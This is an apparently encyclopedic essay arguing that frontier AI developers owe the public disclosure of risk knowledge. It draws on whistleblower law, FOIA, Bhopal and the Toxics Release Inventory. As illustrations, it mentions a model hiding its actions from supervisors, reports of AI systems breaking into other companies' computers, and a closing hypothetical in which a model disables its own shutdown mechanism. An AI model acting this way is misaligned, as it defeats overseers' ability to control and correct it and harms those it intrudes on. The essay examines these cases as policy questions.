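# Democratic self-government as a ground for disclosing collective technological risks

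## The argument and the concepts it uses

The democratic argument for disclosing technological risks, a position in political philosophy, holds that a community cannot properly decide about a technology that endangers everyone if the firms that build it do not share what they know about its dangers. The argument also applies to chemicals, tobacco and oil, but artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and record what goes wrong. In the United States, they are mostly free to choose whether to publish the results.

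AI was also an issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In NBC News's exit poll, 23 percent of voters said data centers, the large computing facilities on which AI runs, were "crucial" in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports the question differently, giving the same total, 56 percent, for "AI and data centers" together. The survey firm SSRS conducted the exit polls for a consortium of US media that included the major television networks. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reported that nearly nine in ten voters named the cost of living as a crucial or major factor.

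The 56 percent is weaker evidence of public worry about dangerous AI than it looks. Shortly before the election, AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), with 44 percent of registered voters calling it very important to their vote. Most voters do think that AI does more harm than good, and those who think so tend to oppose a data center in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But data centers are among the few tangible signs of AI development, as Nazzaro and Frazin point out. Voters could see them and ask what they did to electricity prices. By one count, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballots on restricting data center construction, but they could not vote in the same way on the results of a developer's safety tests.

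No general federal law required developers to disclose those results to voters either. CNA, in an explainer of 16 September 2026, found no broad US requirement that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that had not yet caused concrete harm. California requires large developers to publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks, and several proposed federal bills would go further. The incoming Congress will have to choose among proposals that range from compulsory incident reports to a ban on releasing superintelligent AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Which of these is sensible depends a good deal on how dangerous the models are, and the firms Congress would regulate hold much of the evidence on that.

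### The five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A community is entitled to make, or to authorise others to make, the decisions that put all its members at serious risk.
2. It really makes or authorises such a decision only if it can obtain the knowledge that bears on it, either directly or through people who answer to it.
3. Frontier AI developers hold such knowledge about their models, and others cannot get it.
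4. While developers withhold that knowledge, public decisions about the technology lack full legitimacy, and this includes the decision to leave the developers alone.
5. Developers therefore have a duty to disclose it.

Steps 1 and 2 are moral claims, and step 3 is a factual claim. Step 4 follows from them: if a decision is the community's own only when the community has access to the relevant knowledge, and it lacks that access, then the decision is not properly its own. The word "full" in step 4 matters because every legislature decides without some relevant knowledge, so an all-or-nothing standard would make every law illegitimate. On the more careful reading, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a decision loses more of it the more the missing knowledge would have mattered to the choice. Step 5 follows from step 4 only with a further premise, roughly that whoever controls something that legitimate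 public decisions require must supply it when they can do so without undue burden.

To illustrate the middle steps, suppose a developer finds in testing that one of its models sometimes hides its actions from the people supervising it. In the same month, a legislature votes down a bill that would have required a licence for such models. The vote is lawful, and the members may have had good reasons for it. But they could not weigh the test result, because the company had decided before the debate began not to show it to them. This differs from ordinary ignorance, in which nobody knows the answer, because a party with a stake in the outcome controlled some of the information available to the legislators.

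The same case shows why "can obtain" in step 2 is harder to satisfy than it sounds. A legislature with the power to demand documents could in principle have asked for the test result, but its members had no reason to suspect that it existed. If access means only that anyone who asked the right question would get an answer, the condition requires almost nothing. Step 2 therefore has to include some notice that there is something to ask about. It does not require citizens to read what is available to them. A legislature that leaves an available report unread has neglected its work, but it has not been deprived of information.

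Step 1 still allows a community to hand decisions to an agency or to the market, and it covers only risks that fall on all members and that they cannot avoid by declining to buy the product or by taking a different job. It does not specify which community is meant. American voters and officials have the most direct influence over American developers, but a serious accident with a frontier model might well harm people who have no vote in the United States.

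Kwon (2025) gave a popular version of the argument in *Democracy in the Dark*, published that May. He wrote that citizens should have enough information to understand and shape the forces that govern their lives, and that without it power gathers in a technical elite whose results everyone else must "blindly accept or reject". This condenses steps 1, 2 and 4. Kwon, then a policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, asserts the principle more than he argues for it, and much of his case rests on the consequences of disclosure. He thinks transparency builds trust and prevents the kind of overcorrection that many in finance saw in the reforms after the 2008 crisis. These reasons would no longer support disclosure if it turned out to frighten people or lead to harsher laws. Someone who accepts the five steps would still want disclosure in those cases, because the public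 is entitled to decide even when it is frightened.

Each step has its critics. Defenders of guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's name for rule by a minority said to be specially qualified, reject step 1 and would leave the gravest technical decisions to those who understand them. People who believe that ordinary citizens cannot use technical knowledge see no point in step 2. Others find step 2 too demanding because they think a firm's policy is acceptable as long as it could survive being made public, even if no one publishes it. Sceptics about step 3 reply that early in a technology's life, its developers do not know its dangers either and so have little to withhold. Critics of step 4 say that leaving a lawful business alone is not a decision and so does not require an informed public. Many who accept the first four steps reject the fifth because they think duties of openness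 bind governments but not private companies.

### Legitimacy, self-government, risk knowledge and disclosure

Legitimacy is the moral standing to impose a decision, or to exercise power, over others. It differs from wisdom. If a company's board secretly made the best possible choice about a danger that everyone shares, the people exposed to it could still object that the choice was not the board's to make. Legitimacy also differs from legality and popularity, since a statute may be valid and the public may approve of it only because someone deliberately withheld facts from them. A loss of legitimacy in the sense of step 4 gives citizens a complaint about how the law came about and a reason to reopen it once the facts are out, but it does not mean that they may ignore the law.

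A community governs itself when its members set the terms on which they live. They may do this directly, as voters did in the local data center ballots, or through representatives whom they can question and replace. Representatives make most decisions about AI, which is why step 2 mentions people who answer to the community. Representatives need the knowledge in order to decide, and voters need enough of it to judge whether their representatives decided well.

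Risk knowledge is what a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, about the dangers of its technology. It includes test results, incident records, forecasts and doubts. Doubts count because if half of a safety team thinks a safeguard will fail, that disagreement is worth knowing even though the firm has reached no finding. The phrase "good reason to believe" prevents a developer from escaping the duty to disclose by never writing down a conclusion that its own evidence clearly supports. Much of what developers keep secret, such as source code and commercial plans, is not risk knowledge in itself. Kwon likewise asks for transparency about dangers without the release of every line of proprietary code.

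Disclosure means giving risk knowledge to people outside the firm who have a claim to use it. A firm can disclose to the public, so that any voter, journalist or rival can find the knowledge, or only to a few representatives or regulators, often under a promise of confidentiality. The second route suits details that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as how a tester got a model to help with a weapon. But it can leave the public uninformed. If officials learn that a model is dangerous and do nothing, and voters never find out that the officials knew, voters cannot hold them to account, and the link between a public and its representatives lacks its second half, accountability.

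One possible answer is a mixed arrangement in which the regulator would receive the technical detail, while the public would learn that a danger exists, roughly how serious it is, and what officials did about it. Kwon suggests something similar, with in-depth reports for technical experts and plain-language explanations for lawmakers and the public. He compares this to financial reporting, where companies file detailed accounts and also write summaries for ordinary investors. The comparison is useful but limited, because a citizen who distrusts a summary of catastrophic risk can't escape the risk the way an investor can by selling shares, and so needs some assurance that the summary is fair.

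Existing American rules also each protect people in a particular role. According to CNA, a public company must report a cybersecurity incident if it is material to investors, firms must notify people whose personal data they have exposed, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers. A frightening test result that costs investors nothing, leaks no data and misleads no customer may trigger none of these rules. None of them entitles people to information because they share in governing, which is the role the five steps rely on.

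### What insiders said about step 3

Employees are better placed than outsiders to show that developers hold knowledge nobody else can get, because outsiders cannot point to what they have not seen. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two frontier AI developers, signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Whistleblower law gave them little help, because it ordinarily protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

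One of the signatories, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already put nearly $2 million of his earned equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down, which is somewhat reassuring, but that outcome depended on press coverage.

The letter is good evidence that one channel for information out of the companies was blocked, but much weaker evidence of how much information was held back. Thirteen people at two firms signed it, and people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly list what those agreements covered. Information also gets out in other ways. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to publish model cards, which are standard documents describing a model's uses and possible dangers, although Kwon found the practice uneven across the industry. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI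 systems had broken into other companies' computers, and outside researchers then identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. "Others cannot get it" is therefore too strong as a description of all risk knowledge. Step 3 is defensible if it claims only that others cannot count on getting the knowledge, because what comes out, and when, depends largely on the developer's choice or on luck. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument.

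Federal protection for employees who speak out has hardly changed since the letter. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

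Grassley's bill would at least partly address the signatories' main legal complaint. It would bar retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal AI-related law, a security weakness that could let others steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. That failure need not be illegal under any other statute. A worker would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real.

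Proving retaliation would remain hard. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in this case and that employees still at the company will have noticed. They take no position on whether the dismissal was retaliation. Another question is whom an employee may tell. Legal 500 presents the bill as a remedy for the lack of safe ways to take concerns to the federal government. Disclosure to officials is narrower than the freedom to warn the public, for which Kokotajlo risked his equity.

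## How a public right to know reached private hazards

The demand that information reach the public, not only its officials, is much older than AI. People who make this demand often quote James Madison, the fourth US president, who wrote on 4 August 1822 that "a popular Government, without popular information, or the means of acquiring it," is only the prologue to a farce or a tragedy.

The sentence comes from a letter Madison wrote to W. T. Barry, the first-named member of a committee on schooling in Kentucky, whose legislature had voted money for a general system of education. In the letter, which appears in *The Writings, vol. 9 (1819-1836)*, "popular information" means the learning of the people. Much of the letter answers the complaint that poor taxpayers should not pay for universities that only richer families use. Madison replied that universities train teachers for all the other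 schools and increase the number of people fit to make laws, and that rich and poor families change places over the generations. He also recommended teaching the poor some geography.

Later readers have nevertheless treated the sentence as a defence of open government records. GovInfo's *MADISON, JAMES (4th President of the United States)*, an index to the Congressional Record of 1984, lists an 1822 excerpt, apparently from this letter, under "Freedom of information". According to the blog post *Madison on education* (2006), the reporter Michael Doyle has explained why the quotation does not suit that subject. He is right about what Madison meant. But the democratic argument can use the letter's warning that if only the rich can educate their sons fully, they will monopolise the influence that superior information brings. Madison's remedy was schooling, though, which does not give voters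 access to a company's unpublished test results.

### Meiklejohn's town meeting

The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn came closer to the modern claim in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). He argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech on public questions so strongly because citizens govern, rather than for the sake of the speaker's own liberty. His model was the town meeting, where people gather to decide something, a moderator keeps order, and nobody may talk whenever they like. For Meiklejohn, everything worth saying must be said, even if not everyone speaks. If the moderator silences a speaker because the view seems dangerous, the main victims are the listeners, who must vote without having heard it. He accepted that, on this view, advertising and paid lobbying deserve weaker protection because they serve private interests.

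The argument bears on access to information, since people at a meeting can vote in ignorance even when no one is censored. Meiklejohn included information and doubt, alongside opinion and criticism, among the things citizens must be able to hear to decide well. If voters' need to hear a fact is a reason not to silence the person who knows it, it also seems to be a reason for that person not to hide it.

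A meeting that must not silence a witness still needs a further justification for compelling one to speak, something like the duty to supply knowledge that step 5 presupposes. American courts have not read such a duty into the Constitution, so campaigners have had to get rights to information from legislatures. In McBurney v. Young (2013), the Supreme Court repeated that there is no constitutional right to all the information that freedom of information laws provide.

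### Newspaper editors and the Freedom of Information Act

Campaigners first claimed a right to know about the government. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required federal agencies to announce proposed rules and explain the ones they adopted, but administrators could still largely work out of public view if they preferred. Members of the American Society of Newspaper Editors responded with a campaign for "the people's right to know", as the political theorist Jonathan Bruno (2017) recounts in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*. The campaign's early products included a 1953 book by Harold Cross on the laws governing access to public records.

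A House subcommittee under John Moss spent more than a decade working toward what became the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The law professor David Pozen, in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), describes the alliance behind the Act. Journalists disliked official control of the news, scientists found that secrecy hampered their research, consumer advocates wanted data on health and safety, and members of Congress resented agencies that withheld information from them. The Act allows "any person" to request any federal agency record, for any reason or none, and the agency must hand it over unless an exemption applies. Congress considerably strengthened the Act in 1974.

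The reasoning roughly treats officials as the public's employees. They work for the public and at its expense, so an official who wants to withhold a record has to justify doing so, while the person requesting it does not have to give a reason.

The argument that government owes the public disclosure because it is the public's agent does not apply to private companies. The Freedom of Information Act therefore covers only agency records, and one exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies have supplied. The Supreme Court widened that exemption in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019) by rejecting a test that allowed withholding only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. A citizen can thus use the Act to learn what a company knows only if an agency already has the information and the company's claim to confidentiality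 fails.

### Chemicals, Bhopal and the 1986 Act

Americans had earlier demanded such disclosure from companies under the name of publicity. Theodore Roosevelt, arguing for a federal Bureau of Corporations, said that daylight discourages evil and that publicity "would show us what next ought to be done". He valued it as a guide for government, whereas Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, valued it mainly as a guide for buyers. Brandeis's famous line about sunlight as a disinfectant was chiefly about bankers, as Bruno points out. He wanted investors to see how much commission they were paying, and he expected excessive charges to then fall more or less on their own. But President Wilson and his allies gradually concluded that publicity alone could not contain big business, and by the middle of the century transparency law was mostly about government, according to Pozen.

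The demand for disclosure returned to companies over chemicals, starting with the workers who handled them. These workers often knew a substance only by its trade name. Philadelphia passed an ordinance in 1981 that gave both workers and residents access to information about toxic substances, and New Jersey followed with a state law in 1983. That November, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule that required chemical makers to label containers and supply safety data sheets, and required manufacturers to train exposed workers. The federal rule protected only employees, not people who lived across the road from a plant and breathed the same air.

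On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned a majority of the firm that ran the plant. Many residents did not know what they were breathing, and doctors did not know how to treat them. A Union Carbide team had inspected the plant in 1982 and reported serious safety concerns, but the company did not publish the report. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of another chemical in August 1985 sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

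Most of the victims at Bhopal neither worked at the plant nor bought anything from it, so warning labels and workplace training would not have reached them. Such people would have to work together on much of what they could do with information about the hazard, such as drawing up an evacuation plan or pressing for stricter rules on where a plant may store its chemicals.

Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act set up state commissions and local planning committees and imposed several reporting duties on companies.

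| Who reports | What they report | To whom | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that store hazardous chemicals above set amounts | Which chemicals, how much and where | State commission, local planning committee and fire department | Safety data sheets and a yearly inventory |
| Facilities that accidentally release certain dangerous substances | The substance, estimated quantity, health risks and precautions | State and local emergency bodies | Immediate notice, then a written follow-up |
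| Larger manufacturing plants | Yearly releases of each listed chemical to air, water and land, and waste sent elsewhere | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state | A standard form, which feeds a public database |

The database in the last row is the Toxics Release Inventory. After Congress's phase-in, a plant generally had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, either made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. According to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, the EPA later extended this requirement to other heavily polluting industries, which had to start reporting in 1998 and whose figures became public in 2000. Anyone can look up the figures for a particular plant and chemical. A company may claim that a chemical's identity is a trade secret, but it must still report the quantity.

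The Inventory has two limits that matter for other technologies. Companies may estimate their releases, and Congress did not require them to install new monitors. The forms also report amounts released, so they do not show how likely a plant's own engineers think a disaster is. An inspection report like the one from 1982 could have stayed in the company's files. Congress partly closed this gap in 1990 by telling the EPA to make plants with dangerous chemicals prepare accident plans that include a worst-case scenario. In 1999, amid fears that terrorists could use the scenarios, Congress restricted access to them, and the government made them available in reading rooms instead of posting them online.

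European governments took a broader approach in 1998 when they adopted the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to courts. The United States is not a party. Under the Convention, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Private bodies that perform public functions can count as public authorities, but ordinary companies do not, so the Convention does not require them to answer requests from the public.

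The treaty reaches such companies mostly through the state. Governments must set up systems to collect information about activities that may significantly affect the environment, and citizens can then ask the government for it. Commercial confidentiality can justify a refusal, but not when the information concerns emissions and is relevant to protecting the environment. A protocol that governments adopted in Kyiv in 2003 added pollution registers much like the American one. Even when a threat to health is imminent, the Convention's duty to warn covers only information that a public authority holds. If a company has doubts about its process and no authority has required it to report them, the Convention gives the public no way to learn about them.

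### What the Inventory changed

The best-known evidence on the Inventory concerns investors. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) measured abnormal returns when the EPA first released the figures in June 1989. An abnormal return is the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given the market as a whole. Companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the first day. The higher a company's figures, the more likely newspapers and magazines were to write about its releases.

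So investors learned something from the figures that they had not already priced in. This does not show that the companies went on to pollute less. It is also unclear whether the effect was purely a market one, because investors may have marked the shares down in expectation of lawsuits or new laws. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the reaction varied between them. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found a similar effect in Germany, where listed companies had negative abnormal returns after the publication of a European emissions register.

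Reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999, but it is hard to establish that the Inventory caused the decline, as supporters of right-to-know laws often claim. Nobody had kept a comparable record before the Inventory began, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and plants faced other pollution rules during the same years. Bui tests this common belief in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* by linking petroleum refineries' reports to other data on the same plants.

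Some of the fall may also have been in reported figures rather than in actual releases. A plant that changes its estimation method can report a lower figure while releasing as much as before. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors. The monitors did not always record similar drops when companies reported large ones. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' figures also suggested inaccurate reporting. The 40 percent is therefore best read as a fall in what companies reported. An uncertain part of that fall was real, and an uncertain part of the real fall was due to disclosure.

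Households seem to have taken some notice too. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional data led them to revise their beliefs about how polluted their surroundings were, although earlier research had found that Inventory data did not influence what they did. This effect is on individual choice and most helps those who can afford to choose where they live.

The political effects matter most to an argument from self-government, but they are harder to measure. In 1988, a year before the national figures came out, the chief executive of the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. No share price had yet reacted, so anticipation of a public outcry is a more plausible motive. The first figures showed about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions in a year, and supporters of stricter air pollution law used them. In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous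 air pollutants for regulation. It had been arguing about such pollutants for years, so the Inventory was at most one cause among several. But members of Congress and their voters were now arguing over figures that the companies had previously kept private or never compiled.

### Has transparency become a substitute for regulation?

More generally, Pozen argues that transparency has undergone "ideological drift", the legal scholar Jack Balkin's term for an idea that once served one political side coming to serve the other. In the Progressive Era around 1900, and again from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, reformers wanted openness to make government fairer and more effective and to weaken industry's hold over it. More recently, he says, people have mostly used it to check government agencies, widen private choice and reduce other forms of regulation. His explanations include companies' use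 of freedom of information laws for their own ends and the spread of market-based theories of regulation, but he puts most weight on diminishing returns. As agencies became more open, each new demand for openness interfered more with their work.

Pozen wants people to stop valuing transparency for its own sake and to treat it as an administrative technique with winners and losers, but he does not want to abolish it. The Regulatory Review's *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* (2018) reports that he would pair it with stronger enforcement and funding. As an example of what can go wrong without these, it cites Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court case on corporate political spending, in which many judges pointed to existing disclosure laws as seemingly adequate protection against undue corporate influence.

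The same criticism applies to the Inventory, because it does not limit what a plant may release. A legislature that wants to avoid confronting an industry may well prefer a reporting law to a ban, and AI disclosure laws could serve the same purpose.

One reply is that much of Pozen's evidence is about openness in government. Record requests and open meetings take up officials' time, whereas a company's report on its hazards gives them information they can use. Pozen himself says that Progressive campaigns often targeted private corporations, so a demand that companies disclose what they know about risks is closer to the tradition whose loss he describes. This reply is limited, because a rule that makes companies inform consumers can also replace a rule that protects them.

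Bruno derives duties of transparency from representation, liberty and equality, and holds that they bind private as well as public actors, a claim that needs its own defence. If he is right, citizens are entitled to certain information even if it does not improve regulation. On this view, a legislature that passes a reporting law to avoid a harder decision is at fault for avoiding the decision, and abolishing the reports would make things worse. Bruno agrees with Pozen that requiring disclosure is rarely enough. He wants independent parties to be able to force information out when those who hold it refuse.

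The 1986 Act lets citizens sue a company that fails to report. But in Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment (1998), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against a manufacturer that had filed its overdue forms after the group gave notice but before it sued. The EPA can still seek penalties in such cases. If it does not, a company can withhold its figures until someone gives notice of a suit, then file them late without being held liable in that suit.

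## Why a collective ground differs from an individual one

A family choosing a house and a member of Congress drafting a pollution law could both use the Toxics Release Inventory, but they had different claims to it. The family's claim rested on the individual ground that people should be able to make informed choices about their own lives. The member of Congress could appeal to a democratic ground, which is collective because it rests on a community's claim to govern itself. Both grounds support publishing much the same figures about chemicals, but the individual ground supports much less disclosure about a danger that would strike everyone at once.

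### Consent and warnings

In medicine, the individual ground is informed consent. The doctor explains what a treatment may do, and the patient accepts or refuses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this doctrine replaced trust in the doctor's judgment over the twentieth century with an ethos that sought to put patients in charge of their own care. Asveld (2006) writes in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that the patient has the ultimate authority to decide whether a treatment is acceptable for her.

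Product warnings have a similar purpose, though no one signs them. A manufacturer of drain cleaner owes a shopper a warning because she can use it to refuse the risk by buying something else, avoid it by wearing gloves, or prepare for it by learning what to do if the cleaner splashes.

Consent and warnings also tend to move responsibility from the person who creates a risk to the person who accepts it. A patient who signs a consent form releases the doctor from some liability, as Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* notes. Similarly, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette suggests in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that a new law on environmental hazards could reduce a company's total liability if the company warned potential victims in time. This is reasonable when those people can avoid the hazard. But a frontier AI developer that announced a risk of catastrophe,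 and later pointed out that it had warned everyone, would be shifting responsibility to people who could do nothing about the risk.

Information may not be enough for consent even when a person can refuse. Shrader-Frechette describes a "consent dilemma" in dangerous workplaces. People with education and money understand the risks best and rarely take such jobs, while those who do often have little real choice. In Appalachia, where a few absentee companies controlled most of the land and the jobs, a coal miner could have known every danger of the mine and still had to choose between that job, no job and leaving home.

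### Risks that nobody can decline

Shrader-Frechette separates risks that people choose, such as those of diet drinks or oral contraceptives, from risks that society imposes on them. People can avoid the risks of a diet drink by not drinking it, but someone who has never used a chatbot could still die in a catastrophe that an AI system caused. According to the Santa Clara article, inventors of dangerous technologies have no consent form for the public to sign, and drivers don't ask pedestrians whether they accept the risk from cars.

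Shrader-Frechette holds that imposing a hazard is justifiable only if the people it affects have given free, informed consent and receive compensation. If each of them must agree individually, one refusal would stop a technology that endangers a whole country, and among hundreds of millions of people somebody will refuse. Small children and people not yet born cannot consent.

Requiring unanimity is also a problem because banning a technology imposes risks too. A patient who hopes that AI will speed up the search for a cure could refuse to consent to a ban. If everyone had a veto over both building the technology and forbidding it, no policy would be legitimate, including doing nothing.

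Shrader-Frechette recommends negotiation between companies and the communities they put at risk, with public money for citizens to hire their own experts. She cites a coal-burning power plant in Wyoming whose owner and local people negotiated a plan that paid for roads, recreation, law enforcement, and mental health and social services. She counts such negotiations as successful if the informed, affected public finds the outcome acceptable. This doesn't require every resident to agree, so a plant could be built even if some residents still opposed it. The consent is therefore the community's, although the theory began with the individual patient.

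A negotiation of this kind also requires a town that can refuse. The developer of a frontier model needs sites for its data centers, but the danger the model poses is not located in any particular town.

### What a community can do with the same knowledge

A community has options that its individual members lack. It can permit, forbid, tax, or delay a technology, or make its developers insure against the damage. On the democratic ground, a developer owes the community its knowledge of the risks because the community needs that knowledge to choose among these options.

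The options require different knowledge. To set a tax, a legislature needs some idea of how much harm to expect, whereas a decision to delay depends more on whether a few more years of research would make the technology safer. Insurance requires an estimate of the worst losses. Shrader-Frechette's example is a federal law that, by her figures, capped the liability of nuclear plant owners at $640 million when property damage alone could reach $17 billion. She argues that full liability would cost the industry little if accidents were as unlikely as it claimed. No household could have acted on that argument by buying a different product.

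A patient who sees a doctor has usually accepted the aim of getting well, so the conversation can concentrate on the treatment. But Asveld points out that people often dispute what a technology is for. Opponents of antennas for third-generation mobile phones said that the antennas served only luxury. She also thinks that estimates of technological risk depend more on contestable assumptions than medical estimates do. A community therefore has reason to ask what assumptions lie behind an estimate and what the developer knows about safer ways to get the same benefit.

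Asveld concludes that lay people's views on technology should get more discussion than a patient's do, but that the individual should have less power to decide than a patient has. This is right about any one person, but it does not mean that the public as a whole should only advise, because a community can have the final say even though none of its members does.

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) draws a related contrast. Rights to have an AI decision explained, or to contest it, mostly help individuals correct what a system has done to them. For example, someone refused a bank loan can use an explanation to appeal. The paper argues for a further right to shape the aims of AI systems and the level of risk they may pose, and an explanation of one loan decision would be little help with that.

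Shrader-Frechette argues that the important difference between individual and societal risks is who chooses them. A traveller accepts a risk for herself, while a society typically imposes one on people who have not chosen it, and so must also ask, "How safe is free enough?" She is replying to the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined someone in New York with a tedious job offer there and a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight. He thought it irrational to turn down Chicago because the plane might crash, and he applied the same reasoning to public decisions. When the philosopher John Rawls objected that the example was too small, Harsanyi answered that scale was not a fundamental variable in morality.

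Voting does not remove this difference, because citizens who lose a vote on a dangerous technology have not consented to it. They have, however, had a say equal to everyone else's, which is the feature that *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses to define a democratic process. An equal say is less than a veto, but everyone can have an equal say at the same time. The paper also warns against making a process binding while its participants are uninformed, because it could then commit everyone to a badly made decision.

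The two grounds lead to different duties.

| | Individual ground | Democratic ground |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed the information | Each person at risk who can act on it | The community and those who decide for it |
| What content | The danger to that person and how to avoid or limit it | The danger to everyone, the assumptions behind the estimate, possible safeguards and alternatives |
| When | Before the person buys, uses or is exposed to the product | Before a public decision, including a decision to leave the technology alone, and again when the facts change |
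| In what form | A label, leaflet or conversation | A public account, with technical detail for those who must act on it |
| Whether a waiver is possible | Yes, but only for oneself | Only through the community's own procedures, and a later majority can withdraw it |

A developer could ask all its customers to accept terms that waive any claim to hear about its safety tests. This might remove the individual ground for disclosure, provided the customers understood what they were giving up and had a real choice. It would not affect the democratic ground, even if every citizen were a customer, because accepting a product's terms is not taking part in a public decision.

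### The powerless voter

One objection is that the democratic ground has the same weakness as the individual one. If information about a danger is useless to a consumer because she can't avoid it, the information seems just as useless to her as a voter.

Suppose a citizen votes in a referendum on whether to license frontier models, along with a million other people who are each equally likely to vote either way. Her vote decides the result only if the others tie. The probability of a tie is the number of ways a million votes can split evenly, divided by the total number of ways they can be cast. This is about √(2/(π·10⁶)), or 1 in 1,250.

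Even this figure is too high, because it assumes that each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each had a 51 percent chance of voting yes, a tie would be practically impossible. If she had no idea which way people leaned, and thought every possible count equally likely, her chance of casting the deciding vote would be about one in a million. Most voters also choose representatives rather than policies, which further weakens their influence over any single decision.

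These numbers are a problem for the view that each voter is owed the information because of the difference she alone can make, but on the democratic ground the voters have a claim to it as a group. Together, the million and one voters are certain to decide the referendum, and what they know affects how they decide it. If each voter's small influence were a good reason to withhold a test result, it would be an equally good reason not to tell voters what the referendum was about.

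Citizens also do more than vote. Shrader-Frechette reports that public opposition had defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the United States in the preceding ten years. Consumers can organise as well, and she cites the boycotts of Nestlé products and non-union lettuce. But a boycott leaves everyone else free to go on buying, whereas a law that citizens have campaigned for binds people who never joined the campaign. A measure that binds everyone is much more useful against a danger that one careless developer could cause.

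Organising does not always help, though. Groups that intervened in nuclear plant licensing could question whether a plant would meet the radiation standards, but not whether the standards were strict enough. Better information about radiation would have been of limited use to them there.

A different reply is that citizens share responsibility for what their representatives do. The political theorist Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* that citizens share the blame for injustices their representatives commit, and he looks for ways they can avoid this complicity. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concedes that one person's power to change an election is "atomic", but each vote still alters the count, and the size of a victory can affect what the winner is able to do. In his view, voters become accessories when the people they elect act unjustly. Staying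 at home or choosing not to know is no excuse, and even those who voted against the offender bear some responsibility, because they support and benefit from the same institutions.

If Beerbohm is right, citizens need to know about the risks to meet their own obligations, even if each can change very little. A consumer has no comparable obligation regarding a product she never bought. The review expresses some doubt, since voters can barely see what their representatives do in committee or in private bargaining, let alone control it.

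Beerbohm's view is also hard to use in support of disclosure. The better a developer hides a danger, the less citizens could have known about it, and the harsher it seems to blame them for a law that ignored it. They can still complain that the developer kept them from doing their part in a decision made in their name. That complaint is weaker than the charge that the developer made them accomplices, but it doesn't depend on anyone's vote being decisive.

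### Two cases in which the grounds diverge

Imagine a developer runs 500 trials in which a model manages a simulated computer network and receives an order to shut down. In four, the model disables the shutdown mechanism and keeps working. The fault never shows up in ordinary use, and the developer does not know how to remove it.

A customer who learned that an AI model could interfere with its own shutdown could cancel her subscription, but this would barely reduce her own danger because the developer would go on running the model. Protective equipment wouldn't help either. A legislature, however, could require a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot reach, pay for independent tests, or delay the release of more capable models until someone understood the fault.

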